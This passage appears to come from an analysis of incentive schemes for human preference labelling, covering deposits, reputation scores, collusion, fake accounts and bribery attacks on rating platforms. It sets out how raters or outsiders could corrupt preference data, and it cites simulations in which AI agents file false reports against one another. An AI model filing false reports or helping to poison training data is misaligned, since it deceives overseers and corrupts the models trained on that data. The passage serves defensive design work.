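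The example leaves out the careless auditor, who answers by flipping a coin. That auditor's reputation settles around 0.5, so the average payoff is easy to work out. The table adds this case and one more, and uses each auditor's long-run reputation instead of the worst case.

| Auditor | Votes correct | Average slashing probability | Average payoff per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 0.29 | 3.5 |
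| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| Reverses every honest judgment | 30% | 0.41 | −0.5 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0.50 | −4.0 |

An auditor who flips a coin earns 1.6 points without any effort. Care adds only 1.9 points, so it isn't worthwhile for anyone who values the effort at more than about a third of the reward. In the 50-cent rating example, that effort is valued at 60% of the pay, or 3.6 points here. A fine of about 27 points would make care as attractive as guessing, but a careful auditor would then earn an average of only 1.8 points for effort worth 3.6. The $12 stake has the same problem.

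The saboteur's loss of 4 also assumes that they always know the right answer. A saboteur who is as fallible as an honest auditor and votes against their own judgment will be right by accident 30% of the time and lose only 0.5 per vote.

These incentives are weaker for preference labels. Suppose a careful rater's label matches the reference label 63% of the time. Under the same rules, this rater earns about 2.9 points per label, and an equally careful rater who sabotages the data by reversing every judgment still gains about 0.3 points per label.

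Reputation adds little to the penalty in this example. An incorrect vote lowers the auditor's score, which makes later fines more likely. For a careful auditor, these extra fines total about 0.7 points, compared with an expected immediate fine of 2.3. Because a high score lowers the chance of being fined, the most trusted auditors face the smallest expected fine for a deliberate false vote.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an extended version, lists "trustless data annotation" as one of four applications, alongside auditing, model leaderboards and the governance of AI agents. Its main results are for judging AI reasoning and for tracing which agent in a group caused a failure. It also reports human studies that support the design, with an F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 0.89. These results measure how well the system reaches verdicts, so they leave open whether fines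 made anyone label preferences more carefully.

### Sapien's deposits

Sapien, a company that has supplied labels and preference data to AI developers, built a system around deposits. Under the rules in its *Proof of Quality*, contributors had to lock up some of the company's own tokens before taking on complex tasks. A contributor with a higher reputation score then reviewed each completed task. Reviewers who approved poor work could lose tokens and reputation too.

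| Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Minor, such as an occasional bad task | Warning, retraining or temporary restrictions |
| Moderate, such as repeated problems or false approvals | Up to 25% of the stake, a reputation penalty and requalification |
| Severe, such as fraud | Up to 100% of the stake and permanent removal |

The first level protects honest contributors from losing money over an isolated mistake. It also means that contributors lose almost nothing if they guess occasionally, and the rules don't specify how many bad tasks count as "occasional".

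The fine depends on how much the contributor has deposited, not on how much they gained by cheating. For the same fault, a 25% penalty takes 62.5 tokens from someone who staked 250 and 625 from someone who staked 2,500. A contributor would need to deposit $48 for a 25% penalty to put $12 at risk. Because Sapien set the stakes in its own token, the deterrent would also halve if the token's price halved.

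Larger deposits also raised pay. Someone who locked up 250 tokens for 30 days received 1.004 times the normal reward for each task, while someone who locked up 2,500 tokens for a year received 1.5 times. The top fifth of contributors by performance also received a 1.5 multiplier. But a careful contributor with little money still earned less than an equally careful one with more.

In February 2026, Sapien's chief executive argued for stakes in *Proof of Quality* (Stone, 2026). He writes that the company had tried reputation systems and found them "free to build and cheap to burn", because someone can build up a good score and then sacrifice it on one valuable task. He says that putting money at risk changes this, and that people who are good at the work will choose to stake more on their judgments.

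This understates how much a score can be worth to a contributor. Stone says a score takes weeks of work to build, and Sapien elsewhere describes reputation as a portable professional credential that grows in value. A contributor who expects to use that credential loses something when the score falls. Stone's argument is strongest for contributors who plan to leave, but a deposit deters them only if it is worth more than what they gain by cheating before they go.

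A deposit scheme also needs a way to decide which raters were wrong. In Sapien's *Proof-of-Quality*, as its protocol page describes it, reviewers called validators vote, and the system weights each vote by the validator's stake. Validators who side with the result earn rewards, and the others lose some of their stake. Each validator first submits an encoded verdict that the others can't read and the validator can't later change. This stops validators from copying each other, but it doesn't stop them from predicting what most others will say.

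Agreement with the consensus is a poor test of preference labels. When people split 70/30 on a pair, a fully attentive rater disagrees with the majority of five others 37% of the time, even when all votes count equally. In the earlier example, that failure rate required a $23 stake and cost careful raters 85 cents per task. According to Stone, the first planned use was checking labels and boxes drawn on images, where honest people should disagree much less. He also acknowledges that the company hadn't worked out how to tune the consensus, including how to limit the influence of large stakeholders.

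Three months later, in May 2026, Sapien announced that it would no longer require collateral on every project. Customers could choose among several "assurance modes", and Sapien would use deposits where they added value. The company said it would focus on highly skilled work, such as security, robotics and medical imaging. It also said that the basic weekly tasks many contributors had done for pay would not return in their old form. Sapien also wound down payouts from its earlier task app.

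The change doesn't prove that deposits failed. The announcement gives no data on the quality of staked work, and Sapien may have acted because customers wanted fewer obstacles or because skilled reviewers didn't want to buy tokens. Still, it is telling that Sapien, which had based its argument on putting money at risk, decided within a few months that some projects didn't need it.

Under Sapien's old deposit rules, anyone who withdrew early paid a 20% penalty and lost their accrued multipliers, whether or not their work was good. According to its later announcements, Sapien closed the old vault, dropped that penalty, and opened a new vault that pays depositors up to 20% a year. They can withdraw after 24 hours and face no slashing unless they choose to lock their holdings behind a validator.

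A depositor in the new vault may therefore never rate anything. Depositors who back a validator share the risk of that validator's mistakes. The validator has less reason to be careful when other people's money is at stake, unless backers can recognize bad work and withdraw their support. But backers would find preference labels as hard to judge as everyone else does.

A newer version of Sapien's *Proof of Quality* documentation still describes a pool of staked validators, who score each item from 0 to 100 against a rubric that the customer writes. A precise rubric should make honest validators agree more often, which lowers the stake needed to deter guessing. However, the scores then measure how well a response meets the customer's standard rather than which response people prefer.

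Sapien has also begun using experts to test AI judges, which then review much larger datasets. The company claims that in a pilot with automotive data, its system found all nine errors among 250 labels and cut human review by 74%. Nine errors are too few to establish a detection rate, since a method that catches 80% of errors would find all nine about 13% of the time. It is also unclear whether deposits helped, because the summary of results includes no comparison with unstaked reviewers.

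### Losing points instead of money

Under Sapien's second penalty level, a contributor with repeated problems can lose reputation points as well as tokens, and may have to qualify again before returning to the same work. In theory, a platform could drop the deposit and rely on points alone, as in Freeman and colleagues' forecasting rule, where forecasters wager part of their share of the total weight.

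Points have no fixed price. Their value comes from the better pay or extra work that a rater expects to receive because of them. Suppose a platform pays a bonus of up to 20 cents per task in proportion to a rater's score, and the score is a moving average that moves a fraction λ of the way to each new audit result. Failing an audit instead of passing it lowers the score by λ. The effect then shrinks with each later audit, and the losses add up to

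$$\lambda + \lambda(1-\lambda) + \lambda(1-\lambda)^2 + \dots = 1$$

The sum is 1 for any λ. A failed audit therefore costs the rater as much as the full bonus for the period between two audits. With one task in ten audited, that is ten tasks at 20 cents each, or $2.

In the first example, reputation worth $2 would lower the required deposit from $12 to $10. Eliminating the deposit would require a maximum bonus of $1.20 per task, more than twice the basic pay. A careful rater with a score of 0.75 would then earn a 90-cent bonus and a guesser with a score of 0.5 would earn 60 cents, and the 30-cent difference would just cover the effort. The platform is in effect paying a linear bonus at a later date.

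The delay matters when raters don't plan to stay. With λ at 0.2, about half of the $2 loss falls within the next 30 tasks, so a rater who leaves at that point avoids the rest. A smaller λ spreads the loss over more tasks, so a rater who leaves then avoids more of it. A rater who leaves right after the bad work loses none of the $2, but could still lose a deposit that the platform holds until the audit is finished.

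If the platform weights labels by score, deducting points also protects the data by reducing a rater's influence on the model, which a fine doesn't do. A platform that keeps slashed deposits has a reason to be strict in doubtful cases, because it profits from penalizing raters, whereas it earns nothing directly by deducting points.

A points system does little to deter newcomers, because they have little to lose. A platform can make up for this by requiring a larger deposit from them. In the first example, if an established rater would lose $8 in future earnings after a failed audit, they need a stake of only $4, while a newcomer with nothing to lose needs the full $12. The system would then deter both equally, but the larger deposit would shut out some newcomers.

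### Reppo's locked tokens

Some systems call a deposit a "stake" even though raters can't lose it as a penalty. In Reppo's *Stake-Assured Human Feedback*, voters lock up the company's tokens for a period they choose, and get more votes for a larger deposit or a longer lock. They use these votes to support or oppose submissions and whole markets, called datanets. Reppo offers the resulting votes and rankings as data for training and evaluating AI models.

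Voters can move their support from one voting period to the next, but they can't withdraw the tokens until the lock ends. The documentation mentions no slashing, and the lock lasts equally long whether or not a voter reads the submissions. In terms of the deterrence condition, a careless vote adds nothing to the chance of a penalty, so a larger deposit doesn't deter careless voting.

Poor data could make Reppo's tokens less valuable, which gives voters who hold them an indirect incentive to vote carefully, but this incentive is very weak for small holders. Someone who owns 0.1% of the tokens and saves $30 of effort by voting carelessly would be worse off only if that carelessness cut the tokens' total value by more than $30,000. Voters may also earn more by voting well, but each market sets its own rewards, and the incentive depends on how that market decides which votes were useful.

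Voting power also declines over each voting period. Reppo says this rewards early conviction, but it also rewards haste, since someone who spends a day reading the submissions will have less voting power than someone who decides in the first minute.

The votes also differ from ordinary preference labels because a larger holding can carry more weight. If one person with a large holding prefers the first response and nine people with small holdings prefer the second, the first can win. Reppo presents this as a measure of how strongly people prefer a response, but a large vote may only show that the voter has more money. Its documentation acknowledges that stakes don't create expertise, that concentrated capital doesn't automatically reveal the truth, and that each market's owners have to set the task and decide who may take part.

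Reppo claims that staked competition, in well-designed markets, can produce a useful signal faster than paying people a flat rate for labels, but it offers no measurements. Neither Reppo's documentation nor Sapien's announcements cite an independent comparison of label quality with and without deposits, though one may exist elsewhere. A fair comparison would have to recruit raters first and then assign the deposit at random, with the same average pay for both groups. Otherwise, better labels from the staked group might only mean that careless people had declined to put up the money. The comparison would also have to count the careful people who declined.

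## How one rater can exploit a good score

The deposit examples assumed that a failed audit cost an established rater $8 in future earnings, which let the platform ask for a smaller stake. The real loss depends on how long the rater expects to benefit from a good score, and it may be close to zero for someone about to leave. A good score can also give a rater more influence and lighter penalties, so sabotage does more harm and costs the rater less.

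### What a good score is worth

Suppose a good score lets a rater earn v dollars more each week than they could without it. Economists describe how much the rater cares about the future with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A dollar next week is worth δ today, a dollar in two weeks is worth δ², and so on. A rater who loses the score for good therefore loses

$$\delta v + \delta^2 v + \delta^3 v + \dots = \frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}$$

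Now suppose that guessing for a week gains the rater g and raises their chance of losing the score by q. Guessing doesn't pay if

$$g \le q\,\frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{g}{g+qv}$$

The table assumes that a good score is worth $20 a week and that guessing raises the chance of losing it by 25 percentage points.

| Discount factor per week | Loss from losing the score | Largest gain the score deters |
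|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $380 | $95 |
| 0.80 | $80 | $20 |
| 0.50 | $20 | $5 |
| 0 | $0 | $0 |

Guessing on 100 tasks saved $30 of effort in the earlier example, so this score deters a week of guessing only if δ is at least 0.86.

Ordinary impatience has little effect over such short periods. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study providers who run AI models for customers and put up a deposit they can lose. They point out that an interest rate of 5–10% a year would keep the daily discount factor, δ, above 0.9997. The factor depends mainly on a provider's chance of leaving, which they estimate at 0.5–1.5% a day. That implies a daily factor of about 0.985 to 0.995, although their calculations use 0.92 to 0.98. For a rater, δ is roughly the chance of still doing this work next week.

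Noisy checks also make a good score less valuable. If careful raters have a 10% chance each week of losing theirs by mistake, they would probably have lost it eventually anyway, so the loss shrinks to δv/(1 − 0.9δ). With δ at 0.95, the loss is $131 instead of $380, and the score deters raters from exploiting it for gains of up to $33 instead of $95.

### Raters who plan to leave

In a rater's last week, δ is zero, so the score has no deterrent effect. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, a theoretical study of online reputation, avoid this problem by assuming that people don't know in advance when they will leave. They mention a model by Tadelis in which people can privately sell their name when they leave, so a good name stays valuable to the end. This would be a poor solution for preference labels, because the buyer of a trusted account might be someone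 the platform wants to keep out.

A platform can instead delay pay until it has finished checking the work. If a rater earns $50 a week and the platform holds back the last four weeks' pay, the rater has $200 at risk when they leave. Unlike a deposit, this doesn't require raters to have savings when they start, but they have to live without a month's income. The platform also has little pay to withhold from a rater who has just joined.

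Shang and colleagues apply the same idea to deposits. After a provider asks to withdraw, the amount at risk shrinks steadily to zero over a set period. They suggest 200 days, which is a long wait for an honest rater who needs the money. The steady release also weakens the penalty for bad work that the platform catches late, since only a quarter of the deposit is still at risk after 150 days.

They tested this delay in simulation, together with more frequent audits and heavier penalties for suspicious providers. When the basic penalty was 20% of the deposit, providers who cheated and then left lost an average of 1.2% compared with honest ones, but the margin of error was 2.9 points either way, so they may have gained slightly. When the basic penalty was 50%, they lost 31%. The model behind these safeguards assumes that audits never fail honest work, so it leaves out the main cost a 50% penalty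 would impose on raters.

### One unusually tempting task

A score that deters guessing on ordinary tasks may not deter a bribe. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, works out the condition for networks whose members supply services such as storage, wireless coverage or computing. Each member has a deposit and a reputation level, and each check ends in a pass or a fail. Write S for the part of the deposit that a failure costs, and Φ for the drop in the value of future earnings, at the reputation level where this drop is smallest. Qazi proves that members always prefer honest work only if

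$$S + \delta\Phi \ge \max\left(\frac{g}{q}\right)$$

The maximum covers every way of cheating in every possible situation. If guessing for a week gains $30 and raises the chance of failing by 25 percentage points, the penalty must be worth $120. If someone once offers the rater $500 for a false label that raises the chance of failing by the same amount, the penalty must be worth $2,000. The platform sees only a pass or a fail and can't tell a bribed label from a careless one, so it would also have to impose the $2,000 penalty on careful raters who fail by bad luck.

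Checking valuable tasks more often would reduce the penalty needed, but only if the platform can guess which tasks an outsider would pay to influence.

Qazi also proves that no penalty or reward based on passes and fails can deter a profitable way of cheating that doesn't raise the chance of failing. This applies to the rater who always picks the longer response, if the experts also tend to prefer longer responses.

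### Building up a score and spending it

An adversarial rater can prepare for a single harmful act by doing months of honest work on easy comparisons. The platform pays for these labels, so the preparation costs the rater little. Once the rater has a high score, their labels count for more and they may get access to more sensitive tasks. Sapien's chief executive cited this weakness when he argued for deposits.

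Under some rules, trusted raters risk a smaller penalty than others for a dishonest final vote. In the TRUST example, where a better record lowers the chance of a fine, the expected fine for a deliberate wrong vote is 1.6 points for an auditor with full reputation and 4.0 for one with none. Either auditor would also give up the 6-point reward for a correct vote, so an outsider would have to offer the trusted auditor at least 7.6 points for a false vote and the untrusted one at least 10. The trusted auditor also risks future earnings, but those don't matter to someone who plans to stop after this vote.

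Shang and colleagues propose a rule with a similar feature. With their suggested settings, a provider caught cheating loses 20% of the deposit plus up to 30% more, depending on how suspicious the provider's record already looked. Their proof covers only providers who cheat at a steady rate, so it doesn't cover one who is honest for months and then cheats once.

A platform could instead make fines more likely as a rater's score rises, because trusted raters can do more damage. Under TRUST, a rater with a perfect score would then have a 50% chance of a fine for each wrong vote instead of 20%, and the trusted saboteur's expected fine would rise to 4.0 points. But careful auditors who are right 70% of the time would also lose more points for their honest mistakes. Their average earnings would fall from 3.5 points per vote to 3.2, while someone who flips a coin would still earn 1.6. The reward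 for being careful would shrink from 1.9 points per vote to 1.6, so the rule would deter sabotage but also encourage carelessness.

A platform could also keep a separate score for each type of task, so that a good score on recipes would not make a rater trusted on medical advice. With five types of task, each score would be based on about a fifth as many checks and would be much noisier. Capping any one rater's influence limits the damage without raising fines, but the platform has to pay for several labels on each important pair.

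### Mixing good labels with bad ones

A rater can keep misreporting by doing it rarely enough to stay above the platform's cutoff. Suppose a careful rater agrees with the expert on 63% of pairs and the cutoff is 60%. If this rater reverses a random share m of their labels, agreement falls to 63% − 26% × m, so they can reverse about one label in nine and still average 60%. They could reverse more if they stuck to close pairs, where a reversal barely changes agreement. Raising the cutoff to 63% would remove this margin but also fail about half of all careful raters by chance.

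Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, analyze how the formula for the score affects this strategy. Their reporters are AI agents, not people. The agents compete in simulated settings, such as marketing products on a social network, and can report each other for breaking the rules. A small language model checks the reports, and each agent has a score for its reliability as a reporter:

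$$R = \frac{2+v}{3+v+\phi}$$

Here v is the number of valid reports and φ is the penalty for false ones. A new agent starts at 0.67. With a *symmetric* update, each false report adds 1 to φ, and an agent can stay above its starting score forever if fewer than a third of its reports are false. If each false report adds 3 instead, the limit drops to one in seven. With an *escalating* update, the first false report adds 3, the second 6, the third 9, and so on. If an agent keeps filing any steady share of false reports, its score then falls towards zero.

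The table applies these formulas to 300 reports. The second column shows how many false reports an agent can file without dropping below its starting score, if it files all its valid reports first. The last two columns show the final score of an honest rater who fails 5% or 37% of checks by mistake. The 5% rate would suit easy gold questions, and the 37% rate matches how often Anthropic's researchers and raters disagreed.

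| Update | False reports possible | Score if an honest rater fails 5% | Score if an honest rater fails 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 100 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Each false report counts three times | 42 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Escalating | 9 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Escalation sharply limits the cheat, but it eventually ruins the score of any honest rater who keeps making mistakes. A rater who fails 5% of checks drops below the starting score after about 107 checks. The platform could count only the latest 100 checks, which would keep this rater's score at 0.68, just above the starting point. But then a rater who could pass every check can deliberately fail five in every 100 and be penalized no more than the honest rater.

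In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the escalating rule separated good agents from bad ones better than the symmetric rule in 10 of 12 settings. Removing any agent whose report the checker rejected did best in several settings with heavy abuse. In one setting, however, it did worse than removing agents at random, because good agents sometimes filed mistaken reports and the checker also made errors. These reports concerned violations of written rules, which are easier to verify than preferences, so honest raters who judge preferences would probably suffer more under either rule.

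### Raters with little left to lose

A penalty can weaken each time the platform uses it. Shang and colleagues show this for deposits when each failure costs a fixed share of what remains. Suppose cheating saves 30 cents per task, and audits cover 10% of tasks and always catch cheating. A $3 fine is then just enough to remove the gain. If the platform takes 20% of a $15 deposit, the first fine is $3, the second $2.40 and the third $1.92. Cheating still saves 30 cents per task, so a provider who always cheats comes out ahead.

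Taking the whole deposit at the first failure solves this, but it is very harsh when checks are noisy. In Qazi's model, members instead have to top up their deposit before they can work again, which keeps the next fine at full size. Raters would need savings to do this, and honest raters who had just failed a check by mistake might have to quit.

Probation has a similar weakness. Suppose a rater who fails a weekly check earns $20 less per week until they pass four checks in a row, and any failure restarts the count. With δ at 0.95 and a 10% failure rate for careful raters, a failure costs a rater in good standing about $61. A rater at the start of probation loses only about $12, because they have little progress to lose. Careful raters would also spend about a third of their time on probation.

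Qazi proves that a single step of probation can deter equally well at no greater cost in rewards. In this example, deterring a week of guessing takes a penalty worth $120 even at the bottom of the ladder. The four-step ladder would need a weekly pay gap of about $202, and a one-step ladder about $126. Both are more than twice the $50 that 100 tasks pay. To deter guessing through reputation alone, the platform would probably have to make the loss last much longer, but a rater with a permanently ruined score has a strong incentive to open a new account.

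### Fresh starts

A bad record does less harm to a rater who can start again with a new account. If new accounts are free and the platform treats newcomers as well as established raters, someone can guess until they lose their score, then return the next day under a new name. Friedman and Resnick show why newcomers must then face worse terms than established raters, even though most newcomers have done nothing wrong.

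In their model, people pair up at random each round and choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. Someone who exploits a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. Some people leave after each round and newcomers replace them. If everyone has a permanent name, one round of punishment for each offense is enough to sustain almost complete cooperation. If new names are free, an offender can escape punishment by coming back as a newcomer.

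Cooperation can survive if established players sometimes exploit newcomers, just often enough that nobody with a good reputation wants to give it up and start again as a newcomer. If a tenth of the players leave each round, this reduces the average payoff by about 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better. Punishing newcomers only after somebody misbehaves would help little, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

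A platform could charge raters these dues by paying less for their first tasks. Suppose guessing on 100 tasks saves a rater $30 and raises the chance of losing the account by 50 percentage points. To deter guessing, a new account must then cost at least $60. The platform could charge this by paying 20 cents instead of 50 for each of the first 200 tasks. Honest newcomers would also pay the $60, and an honest rater who lost an account by mistake would have to pay it again.

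A platform could charge an entry fee instead. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a dollar matters 100 times as much to poor participants as to rich ones, so a fee large enough to stop the rich from misbehaving and rejoining keeps the poor out. Similarly, a fee large enough to deter an adversarial rater with a wealthy sponsor would keep out many honest raters.

According to Qazi, opening a new identity isn't profitable if the cost of registering, the extra deposit and the income lost while the old deposit stays locked add up to at least the benefit of escaping probation. In the four-step example, that benefit is about $61 if new accounts start in good standing. If they start at the bottom of the ladder, a rater who has just failed gains nothing by opening a new account, but an honest newcomer gives up at least $80 in the first four weeks. Qazi's condition assumes that each piece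 of equipment can have only one identity. A rater needs only a laptop, so the platform would have to verify people instead.

Shang and colleagues also propose treating newcomers with suspicion, and state that above a certain level of suspicion, taking a new identity doesn't benefit a provider. The idea fits Friedman and Resnick's argument, but the formula for that level is unreliable, because the proof leads to the opposite inequality and compares a newcomer with a provider who has a clean record and so has no reason to start again.

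Friedman and Resnick propose an identifier that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks who someone is and certifies a pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. The platform can then recognize a returning rater without knowing their name, and it can treat newcomers well because they can't be old offenders. However, everyone has to prove their identity to the intermediary, which excludes people without suitable documents. The scheme also doesn't stop a rater from borrowing someone else's identity, which matters even more when one person runs many accounts at once.

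### Why good reputations wear out

A rater who keeps one name for years may still stop doing good work. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived player who may be a type that always behaves well or a type that does whatever benefits them most. Outsiders see only noisy signals of the player's behavior. The paper proves that the second type can't permanently maintain a reputation for behavior that goes against their immediate interest. For a rater, careful reading is such behavior, since guessing takes less effort.

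A strong reputation makes the result of each new check almost irrelevant. Suppose careful raters pass 75% of checks and guessers pass 50%. If a platform thinks a rater is equally likely to be either, one failure lowers its confidence that the rater is careful from 50% to 33%. If it is already 99.9% sure, one failure lowers its confidence only to 99.8%. A trusted rater therefore loses almost nothing by guessing now and then. But the extra failures add up, and the platform eventually learns what sort of rater it has.

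This result concerns the very long run, and many raters would leave before their reputations wore out. It also assumes that a player's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last if outsiders remain unsure of a player's type because it might have changed. Giving recent checks more weight preserves that doubt but, as the moving average showed, also makes the score noisier for honest raters.

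Reputation can also make honest people behave badly. Ely and Välimäki showed this in 2003 using a model of a mechanic who knows whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up. Dishonest mechanics always recommend a new engine. To avoid looking dishonest, an honest mechanic may recommend a tune-up even when the car needs a new engine. Customers who expect this stop coming, so the honest mechanic's concern for reputation drives away business.

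A rater can face the same choice. Suppose a platform is trying to catch raters who push one political party's views. An honest rater sees a pair in which the response favorable to that party is better, but choosing it would make them look like one of them. The more their future income depends on their score, the stronger their reason to choose the worse response.

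## How groups of raters can take over the consensus

Comparing raters with one another works only if most of them are honest and reach their answers separately. If a group controls the majority, its members collect the rewards and the platform penalizes honest raters for disagreeing. The group might be friends on a messaging app, one person with hundreds of accounts, or strangers who all ask the same AI model.

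### When colluders hold the majority

Suppose 30% of raters collude, and the platform sends each pair to five raters chosen at random. The colluders control a pair if they hold at least three of the five places, which happens with probability

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 = 0.163$$

The table shows how often colluders hold a majority with other shares and panel sizes.

| Share who collude | 3 raters per pair | 5 raters per pair | 15 raters per pair |
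|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 21.3% |

Random assignment is a strong defense against a small group. If 3% of raters collude, they hold a majority of the five raters on only about one pair in 3,900. If raters can choose their own tasks, three colluders are enough to control any pair.

These figures assume that all honest raters give the same answer. On preference labels they often don't, and colluders can win with fewer places because some honest raters vote with them. If a share p of honest raters prefers the popular response and a share c of all raters colludes against it, the popular response loses its expected majority once

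$$c > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

To give the less popular response a majority of votes, colluders must make up just under 29% of raters on a pair that splits honest raters 70/30, or 17% on a 60/40 pair. With 30% colluding, the less popular response wins a 70/30 pair 52% of the time, compared with 16% if nobody colludes. Larger panels no longer help, because 51% of all votes go to the less popular response.

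The same arithmetic limits a claim about TRUST, the system for auditing AI reasoning whose fines depend on reputation. Huang and colleagues say that its consensus guarantees correct results with up to 30% malicious participants. In their numerical example, 10% of human auditors are malicious and the honest ones are wrong 30% of the time, so 63% of human votes are correct. If 30% were malicious, only 49% would be correct. Programs and language models also vote in TRUST, and their lower error rates might keep the overall verdict correct, except on questions that only people can judge.

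### How reputation adds to the advantage

A group that gives the wrong answer on every obvious pair would damage its own reputation. If the group makes up 30% of raters and five raters label each pair, its members match the majority only 35% of the time. Members of a more careful group communicate, give the wrong answer only on pairs where they hold a majority, and answer honestly on the rest. They never disagree with the consensus, while honest raters disagree with it on about 8% of the pairs they label.

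Suppose every rater starts with a weight of 1 and loses 10% of it after each disagreement with the consensus. After about 48 pairs, the average honest rater's weight has fallen to two thirds. Two colluders then outweigh three honest raters, so the group needs only two of the five raters on a pair to control the consensus. Honest raters are now outvoted on 35% of their pairs, and their weights fall faster.

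| Pairs each rater has labeled | Average honest weight | Places the group needs | Pairs the group controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 48 | 1.00 to 0.67 | 3 | 16% |
| 49 to 76 | 0.67 to 0.25 | 2 | 47% |
| 77 onwards | below 0.25 | 1 | 83% |

This calculation assumes that every honest rater has the average weight and that colluders always know who else is on a panel. In practice the change would be less abrupt, and a gentler penalty would slow it, but the direction would be the same because only honest raters lose weight.

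The platform can break the loop by updating raters' weights from something the group doesn't control, such as gold questions or the customer outcomes in Hao and Duan's model. It can also hide who labeled which pair, although raters can work that out by sharing screenshots.

### One person with many accounts

Colluders have to find each other and keep an agreement, but one person with many accounts doesn't. These fake accounts are called Sybil identities. On a platform with 1,000 honest raters, adding 429 Sybil identities would make them 30% of the crowd.

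Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a system with no central authority to certify identities can't rule out one person running many accounts, except under unrealistic conditions. Such a system can only require each account to do something that takes resources, such as solving a computational puzzle. Someone with eight times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still run at least eight accounts. The system also has to test every account at the same time, because otherwise an attacker can reuse the same resources to pass the test with each account in turn.

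A person's attention is limited, so a platform could make it harder for one person to run many accounts by asking all its raters to label pairs live at the same hour. This would be very inconvenient, and an attacker with an AI model could still answer for hundreds of accounts.

Letting trusted raters vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. Douceur shows that if q accepted accounts must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets q accounts accepted can use them to approve as many more as they like.

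A company that hires raters can act as the central authority and check identity documents, so Douceur's result mainly concerns open, token-based platforms. Identity checks raise the price of an attack. If renting a verified person's account costs $20, the 429 accounts cost $8,580 instead of almost nothing. That may deter someone who wants to earn a few dollars by guessing, but not a company with a product to promote. The checks also don't stop real people from colluding.

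### Scores that resist fake accounts

A platform can also let people create as many accounts as they like but use a scoring formula that makes the extra ones useless. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied formulas that compute reputation from a network of endorsements, in which users state how much they trust each other. Raters seldom endorse each other directly, but a platform builds a similar network when established reviewers approve newcomers' work.

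They proved that no *symmetric* formula can stop a user from overtaking someone else by using fake accounts. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of endorsements and treats no account as special. An attacker can then build a fake copy of the entire community, including its most trusted member, and the formula must give that member's copy the same score as the original. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version, in which the impossibility holds even if the attacker can add only one account. PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search ranking, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable.

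Formulas that resist fake accounts start from accounts that the platform already trusts. One of them, max-flow, treats endorsements as pipes and scores each user by the most trust that can flow to them from the trusted accounts. An attacker can't raise their score by creating fake accounts, because any trust the fake accounts receive has to come through the honest users who endorsed the attacker.

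An attacker can still use fake accounts to lower someone else's score. Suppose the platform gives Rosa 2 units of trust and Umar 1, and Rosa endorses Umar with 2 more. Umar's score is 3 and Rosa's is 2. If Rosa withdraws her endorsement and instead endorses Umar from a fake account that nobody trusts, no trust reaches him through it. His score drops to 1, and Rosa overtakes him. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes max-flow as resistant to both kinds of attack, but this example supports Loiseau's claim that it protects scores and not ranks.

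Loiseau lists PathRank as resistant in both senses. It scores a user by the single best chain of endorsements from the starting point, and each added link weakens the chain. If someone ranks above Rosa, their best chain therefore doesn't pass through her, so she can't damage it.

Stannat and colleagues also point out that these tests assess accounts one at a time. Under max-flow, Rosa could create ten fake accounts with a score of 2 each. None of them outranks her, but if the platform adds up votes weighted by score, together they have 20 units of influence. The platform can prevent this by calculating one flow for all the voters, which limits Rosa's accounts to the 2 units of trust that she received.

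*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol that limits the harm each malicious user can do. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups' tastes are incompatible. Because the limit is per user, the protocol doesn't replace identity checks. A developer who trains one model for everybody also has to merge the groups' preferences.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

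An outsider can take over a majority vote without controlling any accounts. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe that Andrew Miller devised against systems that pay people for voting with the majority. The attacker promises to pay voters who choose the false answer, but only if that answer loses.

Suppose each rater earns $1 for matching the majority. An attacker wants response B to win and promises to pay $1.10 to anyone who picks B, but only if the majority picks A.

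| What most others pick | Payment for picking A | Payment for picking B |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| B | $0 | $1.00 |

Picking B pays more in both rows, so a rater who cares only about money will pick B whatever they expect the others to do. If everyone reasons like this, B wins and the attacker pays nothing, because the attacker compensates raters only if the attack fails.

The promised bribe can be smaller when honest raters disagree about a pair of responses. If they split 70/30 and nobody else has taken the bribe, a rater who picks the more popular response matches the majority of five others 84% of the time. A promise of 81 cents is then enough to make the other response more profitable.

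For a bribe to work, raters have to trust that the attacker will pay, and the attacker has to be able to see how they voted. On a blockchain, a program can check the votes and make the payment. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) study bribery contracts for the people who validate cryptocurrency transactions. They note that cryptographic proofs can often show that someone did what the briber wanted, so the bribe can be exchanged for the misbehavior simultaneously. The same method could work on a labeling platform that publishes each rater's votes. It is much harder if the company keeps individual labels private, since the briber would have to rely on screenshots.

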